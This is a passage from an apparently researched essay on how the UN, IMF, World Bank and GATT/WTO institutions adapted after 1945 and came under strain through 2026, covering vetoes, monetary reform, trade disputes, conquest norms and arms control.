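or about 0.19 per cent, slightly less than the 0.22 per cent of an elected member before 1965. All ten together have 1.9 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for the original six.

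The amendment did not change Article 109, which sets the votes needed to call a conference to review the Charter. For almost three years, a conference still required the votes of only seven of the fifteen Council members, along with two thirds of the Assembly. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*, a further amendment raised the Council requirement to nine in June 1968. The only other amendment enlarged the Economic and Social Council again, to 54 members, in 1973.

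### Changes without amendment

Since April 1946, when the Soviet delegate abstained on a resolution about Franco's Spain, the Security Council has let resolutions pass even if a permanent member abstains. Two permanent members abstained when the Council asked the International Court of Justice about South Africa's continued occupation of Namibia, and South Africa argued that the request was therefore invalid. The Court rejected this argument in *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971). It found that members had long and consistently accepted that an abstention does not block a resolution, and that a permanent member need only vote against a resolution to stop it.

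The Security Council's enlargement made the practice of not treating a permanent member's abstention as a veto more important. When the Council had six elected members and needed seven votes to pass a resolution, at least one permanent member had to vote for it. Once there were ten elected members and the threshold was nine, the elected members could pass a resolution on their own if no permanent member vetoed it. They did so in December 1973, adopting a resolution on a Middle East peace conference while four permanent members abstained and China did not take part in the vote.

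South Africa also invoked the rule, accepted by Stalin at Yalta, that a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully. The International Court of Justice answered that the rule applies only once the Council has determined that a "dispute" exists, and the Council had put Namibia on its agenda as a "situation". Members can therefore avoid the duty to abstain by calling a matter a "situation". They have very rarely applied the rule since about 1960.

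Peacekeeping began as a way around a veto. In October 1956, Britain and France blocked the Council from acting after Israel, in coordination with them, invaded Egypt. The Assembly met under the Uniting for Peace procedure and, with Egypt's consent, sent about 6,000 lightly armed troops to stand between the armies. The Charter does not mention such forces. They are an example of layering, in which governments add a new arrangement and leave the old one in place. Article 43, which provides for forces for the Council, is still in the Charter but has never been used. When Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, China abstained instead of using its veto, and the Council authorised willing states to use force under their own commanders.

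Layering also caused difficulties when the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for a much larger operation in the Congo, with 20,000 troops. The United States wanted to take away the Soviet Union's vote in the Assembly for falling behind on its dues, and the Assembly avoided formal votes for most of its 1964 session so that it wouldn't have to settle the question. The United States dropped the demand in August 1965. Peacekeeping survived because governments stopped insisting on a clear answer about who had to pay for it.

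China's seat changed hands without an amendment because the Assembly treated the change as a question of who represented an existing member. No new state was joining, so this did not need a recommendation from the Council, where a permanent member could have vetoed it. The United States had delayed the change since 1961 by persuading the Assembly to require a two-thirds majority. On 25 October 1971 the Assembly rejected that requirement by 59 votes to 55, then transferred the seat and its veto from the government in Taiwan to Beijing by 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions.

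Russia took over the Soviet seat in December 1991 without a vote. Leaders of eleven former Soviet republics supported its claim, President Boris Yeltsin wrote to the secretary-general, and no member objected. The other permanent members were reluctant to discuss who deserved a permanent seat. When Serbia and Montenegro claimed Yugoslavia's place the next year, the General Assembly told them to apply as a new member. The legal arguments differed somewhat, since most of Russia's neighbours had agreed to its claim, unlike most of Serbia's, but Russia also had nuclear weapons and a permanent seat that nobody wanted to leave empty. Article 23 of the Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics as permanent members.

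Governments had to amend the Charter to change the number of seats or votes, because it specifies both exactly. Where the Charter was vague or had no rule, they could adopt a new practice if enough of them accepted it. Both methods left the veto intact.

### The Triffin dilemma

The monetary rules had a weakness that redrafting the exchange-rate clauses would not have fixed. As trade grew, central banks needed larger reserves to defend their fixed rates. Too little gold was produced at $35 an ounce to meet this need, so the banks held dollars, which the United States supplied by paying out more abroad than it took in. Each extra dollar was also a possible claim on American gold. In 1959 the economist Robert Triffin warned Congress of this problem, now called the Triffin dilemma. Ending the American deficits would leave the world short of reserves, but continuing them would eventually make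 foreigners doubt that the United States could keep its promise to exchange dollars for gold.

The figures below are rounded and in billions of dollars, at the official gold price.

| End of year | American gold | Foreigners' liquid dollar claims | Gold per dollar of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 23 | 9 | $2.56 |
| 1960 | 18 | 21 | $0.86 |
| 1965 | 14 | 29 | $0.48 |
| 1970 | 11 | 43 | $0.26 |

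Even if no gold had left the country, claims growing at the pace of the 1950s would have caught up with the 1950 stock in

$$\frac{\ln(23/9)}{\ln(21/9)/10}\approx 11\ \text{years},$$

or in 1961. Gold did leave, so claims exceeded it by 1960.

Only governments and central banks could demand gold from the Treasury, and they held roughly half of these dollars. But central banks could quickly acquire the rest. If a German company sold its dollars for marks, the German central bank had to buy them to keep the mark from rising, and could then ask for gold.

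In 1966 the economists Emile Despres, Charles Kindleberger and Walter Salant argued that Triffin had exaggerated the problem. The United States, they said, was acting as the world's bank, taking short-term deposits and making long-term loans, and no bank keeps enough cash to repay every depositor at once. This was a good argument about dollars in general, and foreigners have held far more of them since 1971 than before, with no gold behind them. It was weaker on the promise to exchange dollars for gold, because the United States had no lender of last resort that could create more gold. American inflation in the late 1960s, as the government paid for the war in Vietnam and new social programmes, brought the crisis sooner than the growth of foreign dollar holdings relative to American gold would have on its own.

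Governments tried to repair the system before they gave it up. From 1961 the United States and seven European countries sold gold together in London to hold down its price. France left the pool in 1967. After Britain devalued the pound that November, demand for gold surged, and the pool closed in March 1968. The members of the Fund then amended its Articles to create special drawing rights, a reserve asset that the Fund issues to members in proportion to their quotas. This was a small step towards the international money that Keynes had wanted. Members received about $9 billion worth between 1970 and 1972, but the amount was too small and came too late to replace the dollar.

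On 15 August 1971 President Richard Nixon stopped selling gold to foreign governments and put a temporary 10 per cent surcharge on many imports. The Fund's managing director learned of the decision shortly before Nixon announced it. In December the main economies agreed on new fixed rates, with gold at $38 an ounce, but by March 1973 the largest European currencies and the yen were all floating against the dollar.

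### From guarding pegs to lending in crises

The end of the pegs gave governments an opportunity to write new monetary rules. A committee of twenty governments spent two years trying to design a reformed system of stable but adjustable rates, then gave up in 1974 after oil prices quadrupled. Soifer's permissive condition was present because the old constraint had gone, but no design suited the United States, Europe and the poorer countries alike. An amendment that took effect in 1978 mainly legalised what members were already doing, since most of the large ones had been in breach of the Fund's Articles for the previous five years. It allowed each member to choose any exchange-rate arrangement except a link to gold, and gave the Fund the job of overseeing members' policies.

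The amendment also preserved the American veto over further amendments. The American share of the votes was falling towards 20 per cent, at which point the United States would have lost its power to block an amendment on its own. Members therefore raised the required majority from 80 to 85 per cent.

With no pegs to maintain, the Fund might have closed. Instead it expanded one of its original activities, lending to countries that ran out of foreign currency, and attached more conditions to the loans. This is an example of conversion, in which an old institution takes on a new purpose. The change had begun before 1971. Since the 1950s, the Fund had offered lines of credit in return for promises about budgets and bank lending. Britain borrowed $3.9 billion after a sterling crisis in 1976 and had to cut public spending. After that, rich countries almost stopped borrowing, and the Fund's borrowers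 were mostly poorer countries that had little say in its decisions.

In August 1982 Mexico told its creditors that it could not repay its debts on time. It owed money to hundreds of banks, each of which would have preferred to withdraw while the others lent more. The Fund's managing director, Jacques de Larosière, refused to approve a loan of almost $4 billion until the banks had committed $5 billion of new money. The Fund had taken on a role that no single bank or government could easily fill, getting many lenders to act together while it supervised the borrower's policies.

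The Fund's loans grew much larger than the original rules normally allowed, which was a quarter of a member's quota each year. In December 1997 the Fund promised South Korea $21 billion, about nineteen times its quota, after foreign banks refused to renew their short-term loans. Korea recovered quickly. In Indonesia the Fund first recommended closing sixteen weak banks, and the closures set off a run on others. Its loan conditions there also covered matters such as the clove monopoly. Critics thought the budget cuts and high interest rates the Fund called for had deepened the recession. Defenders answered that governments came to the Fund when they had already run out of money, so hardship was likely whatever it advised. Both claims were partly true, and the Fund later conceded that its early budget targets for Asia had been too tight.

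In his essay for Engelsberg Ideas, Sargent writes that a Fund founded for Keynesian purposes became an advocate of the free-market globalisation that Milton Friedman favoured. Its treatment of capital controls is the clearest evidence. Hamilton points out that the founders had left these controls to each state. In 1997 the Fund's management sought to amend the Articles to make freeing capital movements one of the Fund's purposes. Support faded as the Asian crisis spread, and members never adopted the amendment, though the Fund could persuade or pressure individual borrowers to open their markets.

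Conversion kept the Fund going but did not guarantee it enough work. After the Asian crisis, many governments built up their own reserves so they would not need to borrow again. The Fund's outstanding loans fell by more than four fifths in the four years to 2007. It was preparing to cut several hundred jobs when the 2008 financial crisis brought borrowers back.

### From a tariff agreement to a trade court

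Governments adapted the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade mainly through eight rounds of negotiation between 1947 and 1994. Bargaining in pairs was practical for the 23 countries in the first round, which had 253 possible pairs, but the 62 countries in the Kennedy Round of 1964–67 had 1,891. The larger industrial economies in that round therefore started from a general cut of 50 per cent and negotiated exceptions. They cut tariffs on manufactures by about a third, and the Tokyo Round of 1973–79 cut the remaining tariffs on manufactures by about a third.

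Chad Bown and Douglas Irwin, two economists who went back to the early records, estimate that average tariffs started at about 22 per cent, not the 40 per cent often cited. Tariffs later fell to under 5 per cent, and the agreement made that fall hard to reverse. But governments kept much of farming and clothing, which mattered most to many poorer countries, outside the normal rules. As tariffs fell, subsidies and product standards became more important barriers. The Tokyo Round dealt with them by layering, adding a set of separate codes that each government could sign or ignore. Most poorer countries signed few of them.

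The Uruguay Round, from 1986 to 1994, replaced the choice of which trade agreements to sign with a single package. Governments that wanted the tariff cuts also had to accept new rules on services, patents and farm trade. The package was formally voluntary, but the United States and the European Community planned to leave the old GATT agreement once they had joined the new World Trade Organization. A country that stayed outside would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets, so few exporting countries could realistically refuse. Poorer countries obtained a promise to phase out quotas on clothing over ten years.

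The World Trade Organization (WTO) opened on 1 January 1995. Congress, which had never voted on the International Trade Organization proposed in the Havana Charter, had approved the WTO by 288 votes to 146 in the House and 76 to 24 in the Senate. The charter's benefits had been mostly hypothetical in 1949, but by 1994 many American companies were already exporting under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and wanted stronger protection for patents and services.

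The process for settling disputes changed the most. Under the old agreement, a panel of experts judged a complaint, but its report took effect only if every government agreed, including the loser. Under the new rules, a report took effect unless every government, including the winner, rejected it. The losing side could appeal to a standing body of seven judges, three of whom heard each case. If the loser did not comply, the winner could raise tariffs on its goods by an amount equal to the damage.

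In March 2002 the United States put tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, and the European Union prepared to tax about $2.2 billion of American goods, many from politically important states. President George W. Bush withdrew the tariffs within a month of the ruling. A small country could threaten much less, so it gained less from winning a case. Even so, governments brought nearly 400 complaints between 1995 and the end of 2008, compared with about 300 in the 47 years of the earlier General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

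Making new trade rules also became harder. The WTO's members normally decide by consensus, and by 2008 there were 153. A round of negotiations that began at Doha in 2001 broke down in July 2008, partly over how far India and China could protect their farmers. The WTO's judges kept interpreting texts from 1994 that members could rarely revise. Appointing appeals judges also required consensus, which later let one government halt appeals by blocking appointments.

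### What happened to conquest

Article 2(4) of the Charter, which bans the use of force against another state's territory, has never changed. In *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001), the political scientist Mark Zacher published data that seemed to show the ban working. By his count, reproduced in Goettlich's *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (2025), land changed hands in 75 of 92 territorial conflicts (82 per cent) between 1648 and 1945, but in only 12 of 40 (30 per cent) between 1946 and 2000. Territorial conflicts were slightly more frequent per year in the later period than between the world wars, though there were also far more countries. Zacher attributes much of the decline in land changing hands to a norm of territorial integrity.

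In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), Tanisha Fazal, who studies how states disappear, also credits norms for the decline. She treats the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths because the invaders removed the governments, even though the United States did not want to annex either country and the borders did not change. According to Goettlich, she argues that the rule against taking land has encouraged states to replace foreign governments instead. If so, some of the fall in annexation reflects a change in what conquerors do with the countries they defeat.

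In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Dan Altman (2020) used a fuller list that included many small seizures missing from earlier accounts. He found that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of states remained much more common than scholars had thought. Before 1945, attackers often began a war and then occupied a large area. Later they more often seized a small area, preferably with few people and no garrison, and hoped that the owner would not fight. Argentina tried this in 1982 in the Falkland Islands, which had about 1,800 inhabitants and a few dozen British marines, but Britain fought back. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his later book, describes a list of 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024.

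The two sets of findings are compatible if one accounts for the size of the territory seized. The Economist found in Altman's data that violent attempts to take territory, excluding small islands and unpopulated areas, fell from roughly one a year after the First World War to almost none. Altman thinks states were mainly avoiding acts likely to start a war, because a rule against conquest as such should have reduced small seizures as well. He regards the change in conquest as a symptom of war's decline, not its cause. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, add that the land is often of little value and suggest that officers seize it partly to advance their careers.

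Governments also refrained from some conquests before the Charter. Goettlich finds that European states took no established colonies from one another between 1815 and 1914, although they conquered non-European peoples with great brutality. When British and French expeditions met at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, in 1898, France withdrew without a fight. Nineteenth-century European governments could thus keep a rule against conquest among themselves while denying its protection to everyone else. The Charter stated the rule for all members, and decolonisation then brought most of the excluded peoples under it.

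The wording of the Charter probably did little by itself. Article 10 of the League Covenant used nearly the same words and promised more, yet failed. *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory* (Hensel, Allison and Khanani, 2009) examined two centuries of treaties and found that general guarantees of territory were associated with less conflict, mainly through pressure from other states that accepted the norm. Treaties that prohibited only taking territory by force were associated with more conflict, perhaps because governments tend to sign them where they already expect conflict. Nuclear weapons and American alliances also made large wars more dangerous after 1945, and no data set can fully separate their effects from the Charter's.

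Enforcement of the Charter's ban on conquest depended heavily on other governments' interests. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975 and annexed it the next year. The Security Council called on Indonesia to withdraw, but the United States and Australia valued Indonesia as a partner, and the occupation lasted until 1999. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, the Council unanimously declared the annexation void, and an American-led coalition drove Iraq out within seven months. In Kuwait, the United States also had strong reasons of its own to enforce the ban, including oil, and the Charter made it easier for Washington to assemble a coalition and for Arab governments to join.

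## The settlement under strain, 2008 to December 2026

When Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the Security Council could not respond as it had when Iraq annexed Kuwait, because Russia had a veto. Thirteen members voted for a draft resolution declaring the Crimean referendum invalid, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it. In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine and vetoed a draft deploring the invasion. Norway's delegate said that Russia should have abstained as a party to the dispute, a duty Stalin had accepted at Yalta, but nobody tried to enforce it.

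Two days later the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly under the Uniting for Peace procedure, which Russia could not veto. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia kept fighting.

| Date | Draft before the Security Council | For–against–abstaining | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | Referendum in Crimea invalid | 13–1–1 | Russian veto |
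| February 2022 | Russia to withdraw from Ukraine | 11–1–3 | Russian veto |
| September 2022 | Annexation of four more regions invalid | 10–1–4 | Russian veto |
| October 2023 | Pauses in Gaza for aid | 12–1–2 | American veto |
| December 2023 | Ceasefire in Gaza | 13–1–1 | American veto |
| February 2024 | Ceasefire in Gaza | 13–1–1 | American veto |
| March 2024 | Ceasefire in Gaza for Ramadan | 14–0–1 | Adopted |
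| November 2024 | Ceasefire in Gaza | 14–1–0 | American veto |
| February 2025 | Swift end to the war in Ukraine | 10–0–5 | Adopted |
| June 2025 | Ceasefire in Gaza | 14–1–0 | American veto |
| September 2025 | Ceasefire in Gaza | 14–1–0 | American veto |
| November 2025 | American plan and international force for Gaza | 13–0–2 | Adopted |

The United States wrote two of the three drafts that passed and abstained on the third. The February 2025 text did not name Russia as the aggressor, and Britain and France abstained rather than veto it.

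The drafters of 1945 never expected the Council to coerce a permanent member, so its failure to act over Ukraine follows from the voting rule they chose. The American vetoes over Gaza are harder to defend this way, because calling for a ceasefire there carried little risk of war among the great powers. Since April 2022 the Assembly has met within ten working days of any veto to debate it. The debates make vetoes more embarrassing, but permanent members still cast them.

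### Force without authority

Russia now occupies roughly a fifth of Ukraine and claims to have annexed more land than it controls, in the largest attempt to take territory in Europe since 1945. In October 2022, 143 governments voted in the UN General Assembly to reject the annexations, and five, including Russia, voted against.

The United States has also used force without the Council's approval. American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In January 2026 American troops raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in what Washington called a law-enforcement operation. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a wider air war against Iran. President Donald Trump said the aim was to prevent Iran from developing a nuclear weapon (WTOP News, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, 2026). The Charter's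 self-defence clause requires an armed attack, and most international lawyers don't accept that a weapon a state might build later counts as one.

This is not entirely new, since the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Council's authority. The rule against taking land has held up better than the general ban on force. Trump refused for a year to rule out taking Greenland from Denmark by force, then ruled it out in January 2026 after European governments objected strongly. But within four years, two of the five permanent members have broken the ban on force on a large scale, and the Council could not act against either.

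### Unpaid dues

The UN depends on its members' dues, and its largest contributor, the United States, pays late or not at all. Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) reports that in October 2026 India's delegate told the General Assembly's budget committee that members owed $1.46 billion to the regular budget and $4.1 billion for peacekeeping. One country owed over 90 per cent of the regular budget debt, and two owed about 88 per cent of the peacekeeping debt. The United States had paid $827 million in September but still owed more than $4 billion. But 141 of the 193 members had paid their regular dues in full by the end of September, five more than a year earlier.

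The Assembly responded by cutting the regular budget for 2026 to $3.45 billion, about 7 per cent less than the year before (Navarro, *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*, 2026). Some 2,900 posts were abolished on 1 January, and in July the Assembly approved a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, a cut of 10 per cent. Navarro points out that a smaller budget doesn't help if the money still doesn't arrive. The UN's controller said on 1 July that the organisation had no cash for its regular budget beyond August (Xinhua, *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix*, 2026).

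A UN accounting rule some 75 years old made the shortage worse. If the Assembly approved a budget of $100 million, members paid only $80 million, and a hiring freeze held spending to $78 million, the UN had to credit members with the whole $22 million it had not spent, although it held only $2 million of that in cash. Even members in arrears received a share. In June 2026 the Assembly suspended this practice for a four-year trial, so that the UN returns only money it has received. The controller said that without the change the UN would have had to give up $420 million of its regular budget in January 2027, about an eighth of the total.

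Article 19 of the Charter takes away a member's vote in the Assembly once its arrears reach the dues charged to it for the preceding two years. The United States pays 22 per cent of the regular budget and about 27 per cent of peacekeeping, so at 2026 levels two years' dues come to

$$2\times(0.22\times 3.45+0.27\times 5.1)\approx 4.3\ \text{billion dollars}.$$

The real threshold is somewhat higher, because earlier budgets were larger, but American arrears of more than $4 billion are not far below it. The United States failed to enforce the same rule, Article 19, against the Soviet Union in the 1960s. In 1999 Congress released enough money to save the American vote, and a similar late payment is the most likely outcome this time.

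### Withdrawals

The United States left the World Health Organization on 22 January 2026, a year after Trump gave notice. The agency, founded in 1948, had already cut its two-year budget by about a fifth. That month Trump also ordered his government to leave or stop funding 66 international bodies, 31 of them connected to the UN. Under an earlier notice, the United States is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, at the end of December 2026.

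Such departures have been reversed before. The United States left UNESCO in the 1980s and again in 2018, and came back both times. It left the International Labour Organization in 1977 and returned in 1980. Both agencies survived, though they lost staff and programmes. Trump's list of 66 did not include the UN itself, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the World Trade Organization (WTO), the International Atomic Energy Agency or the civil aviation organisation.

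Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, described the policy as a diet. According to KSAT's *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026), he said the organisation had tried to become "everything to everyone" and should go back to peace and security. The permanent members' vetoes hamper the UN most in that area.

### Ten polls and no Secretary-General

António Guterres's term as secretary-general ends on 31 December 2026. A successor needs nine votes in the Security Council and no veto. Council members have been testing candidates in secret, non-binding straw polls since 30 July. Since October the permanent members have used red ballots, so everyone can count their objections without knowing who made them.

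The tenth poll, on 30 November, again produced no winner. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* gives the figures. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who runs the UN's trade and development body, had eleven votes in favour and four against, including two from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight in favour, but only one permanent member opposed her, down from three ten days earlier. Because any permanent member can veto a candidate, Nusseibeh may be closer to the job despite having less support. By 4 December the Council still had no candidate it could recommend.

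The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026) mentions two fallback options, an acting chief or an extension of Guterres's term. The Assembly has used the second before, in 1950, when it extended Trygve Lie's term by three years after the Soviet Union vetoed a new one. The Council has also had a longer deadlock than this one, in 1981, when it held sixteen rounds of voting, with China vetoing Kurt Waldheim every time, before settling on someone else in mid-December. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, cited in Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*, thinks a last-minute compromise is more likely than a vacancy.

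Reform of the Council itself has made little progress. The Council still has fifteen seats, so only about one UN member in thirteen sits on it. In September 2024 the United States supported two permanent seats for Africa, but without vetoes, whereas the African Union wants those seats to carry vetoes for as long as any country has one. Italy, Pakistan and others oppose new permanent seats altogether. To enlarge the Council, 129 countries would have to ratify the change, including all five permanent members.

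### Appeals into the void

Judges on the WTO's appeals body serve four-year terms. From 2017 the United States used the consensus rule to block every new appointment, and in December 2019 two terms ran out, leaving one judge when three are needed to hear a case. American officials complained that the judges had invented obligations governments never accepted and took too long to rule. The Obama administration had made some of the same complaints, and the Biden administration kept blocking appointments. *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026) reports that the United States blocked the selection of judges for the hundredth time on 25 September 2026.

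Panels of experts still judge complaints at the WTO. But the losing side can appeal, and a panel's report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending. Because there is no one to hear appeals, an appeal now blocks the report indefinitely. In 2018 the United States put a 25 per cent tariff on imported steel. Panels ruled against it in December 2022, and the Americans appealed the following month and kept the tariff. By contrast, President Bush dropped his steel tariffs within a month of losing in 2003. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) counts 25 such appeals "into the void".

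Some WTO members have built a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose participants promise to take appeals against one another to arbitrators from a pool of ten. Including Cambodia, it has 62 participants, who account for 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. China, Japan, Britain and the European Union belong to it. The United States does not, so it can still block a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the appeal.

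Governments still use the WTO's dispute system, but they bring far fewer cases than they used to. In The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, who heads the WTO, calls the idea that the system has stopped working the "most frustrating myth". The article reports 55 new cases despite the paralysis of the appeals body. Many governments that lose a case also choose not to appeal. But 55 cases in nearly seven years is about eight a year, compared with about 28 a year between 1995 and 2008, so governments seem to expect much less from winning.

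In 1998 WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on software downloads, e-books and other electronic transmissions, and they repeatedly renewed the agreement. Renewal also required consensus, which members failed to reach at a conference in Yaoundé in March 2026, partly because poorer countries wanted the revenue. The agreement lapsed. By May, 60 of the 166 members had signed up to a permanent version among themselves.

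### Tariffs and the courts

The tariffs of 2025 broke the WTO's main rules more openly than the blockade did. On 2 April Trump announced a 10 per cent duty on most imports and higher rates, up to 50 per cent, for dozens of countries. The duty on Chinese goods was 145 per cent for a few weeks. The average American tariff rose from about 2.5 per cent at the start of the year to well over 10 per cent. The United States had promised at the WTO to keep its tariffs within fixed ceilings and to charge all members the same rate unless an exception applied, and the new tariffs broke both promises. Japan and the European Union accepted tariffs of 15 per cent on most of their exports in return for relief from higher ones.

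American judges did more to restrain President Trump than WTO panels did. He had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency-powers law, and three American courts in turn held that the law did not allow them. The last was the Supreme Court, which ruled six to three on 20 February 2026. By then importers had paid more than $130 billion in tariffs under that law. Within hours of the ruling, Trump announced a new 10 per cent duty under a different law, which allows such duties for 150 days unless Congress extends them. His officials also opened investigations under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president respond to foreign practices he considers unfair. The judges were interpreting American statutes, so a tariff that breaks WTO rules can survive in court if Congress has authorised it.

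Brazil has taken the newer duties to the WTO. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that members considered Brazil's request on 24 November. The United States can block a first request for a panel but not a second. If Brazil then wins, the United States can still block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

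### The Fund and the Bank

Borrowers were returning to the International Monetary Fund by April 2009, when the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed to triple the Fund's lending resources to $750 billion. Rich countries borrowed from it for the first time since the 1970s. Greece's loan in 2010 was 32 times its quota, compared with 19 times for South Korea's in 1997. By 2025 members owed the Fund roughly $160 billion, and Argentina owed about a third of that.

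Members have found it much harder to agree on how to divide votes. In 2010 they decided to double the quotas and shift about 6 per cent of the total towards faster-growing economies. Congress took five years to approve the change, so it took effect only in January 2016. China now has about 6 per cent of the votes but produces about 17 per cent of world output. In December 2023 the Fund's governors approved a further 50 per cent increase, in proportion to existing quotas, which would leave every share unchanged. Even this needed American consent, and it missed its first deadline in November 2024. The governors also asked for ideas by June 2025 on a new way of dividing quotas, but that date passed without agreement.

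The American veto explains some of this caution. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85 per cent. If other members' votes rose by a tenth of the present total and America's stayed the same, its share would fall to

$$\frac{16.5}{110}=15\ \text{per cent},$$

and the others could outvote it. Governments that grew tired of waiting have set up lenders of their own, such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched in 2016 with 57 founding members. They also kept their places in the older institutions.

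The Fund and the World Bank have lost the least of the 1940s bodies that the second Trump administration has attacked. In April 2025 Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, accused them of spending too much effort on climate and social questions but said the United States would stay and use its influence. The Bank and its affiliates commit more than $100 billion a year. Trump's government proposed $3.2 billion for the Bank's fund for the poorest countries, less than the $4 billion Biden had pledged. The Bank has moved toward the American position, for example by ending its long refusal to finance nuclear power.

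### The end of New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. The two governments had already used the one extension the treaty permitted, so it expired on 5 February 2026.

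Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep to the limits for another year, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. Negotiations had still not begun by December, writes Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). China has perhaps 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and sees little reason to accept limits while the gap is so large. When earlier limits expired in 1977 and 2009, Washington and Moscow promised to keep respecting them, or at least their spirit, while they negotiated. Many American and Russian missiles can carry more warheads than they do now, so either country could expand its arsenal quickly without building new missiles.

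The leaders of the three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable. Their declaration did not mention the wars in Ukraine or Iran (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026), and Putin said it set no ambitious goals. Kimball points out that the five recognised nuclear powers had made a stronger statement in January 2022, which included the aim of disarmament. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, so the wording of such declarations is a poor guide to how governments will behave.

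### The treaty review and Iran

The 191 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review it and, for the third time running, could not agree on a final document. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), negotiators had already removed from the text a finding that Iran had not complied with its obligations, a call for a successor to New START, and any expression of concern about North Korea. A sentence saying that Iran must "never" develop nuclear weapons stayed in brackets because members still disputed it.

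The conference's president did not name which countries had held out. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a single regional issue, Iran, and compares the failure with those of 2015 and 2022. Jiji Press's *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributes the result to disagreement over disarmament. Goodman's explanation is more plausible given the quarrel between the American and Iranian delegations, although the text contained so little on disarmament that it would have disappointed many other members anyway.

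In Iran itself the inspection system has lost sight of the most dangerous material. Just before the attacks of June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. In the Agency's units that was

$$\frac{441\times 0.60}{25}\approx 10.6$$

significant quantities, or enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Iran then restricted inspections, and by May 2026 it had still not let inspectors into the sites the United States had bombed. Bombing can destroy centrifuges, but it also gave Iran a reason to stop telling inspectors where the uranium was. Iran nevertheless remained a member of the treaty, at least until the conference.

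A Security Council procedure from 2015 did work against Iran, because no permanent member could veto the return of sanctions. They would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and only four of the fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. The sanctions returned that September, but Russia and China have refused to recognise them.

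North Korea is still the only country to have openly exploded a nuclear device this century. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023. In October 2025 Trump said the United States would resume testing on an "equal basis" with others, but his energy secretary explained that this meant tests without a nuclear explosion.

### Premature obituaries

People have often declared these institutions dead too early. The economist Lester Thurow said in 1988 that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was dead, seven years before the WTO opened. Only four of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's eleven review conferences have agreed on a full final declaration, but at one of the other seven, members extended the treaty indefinitely. RIA Novosti, in *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026), reported that Russia's foreign ministry did not regard the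 latest failure to agree as a tragedy. Russia has an interest in that view because it blocked the 2022 document, but the record supports it. Inspections, export controls and the duty not to build bombs all continue without a final document.

Much of the trading system also still works. The WTO estimated in 2025 that about 72 per cent of world trade in goods took place on its ordinary equal-treatment terms, down from about 80 per cent. The United States buys only about 13 per cent of the world's imports, and most other countries have not responded to US tariffs by raising tariffs on one another. A WTO agreement to limit fishing subsidies took effect in September 2025, after two thirds of members accepted it.

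The optimists' case is weakest on security. The UN usually recovered in the past when the United States decided to pay, as in 1999, or to drop a demand, as in 1965. This time the American government says it wants a smaller organisation. The Security Council still renews peacekeeping missions, and it adopted 46 resolutions in 2024. But it closed its mission in Mali in 2023 at the host government's request, and under American and Israeli pressure it has decided to end its mission in Lebanon after December 2026.

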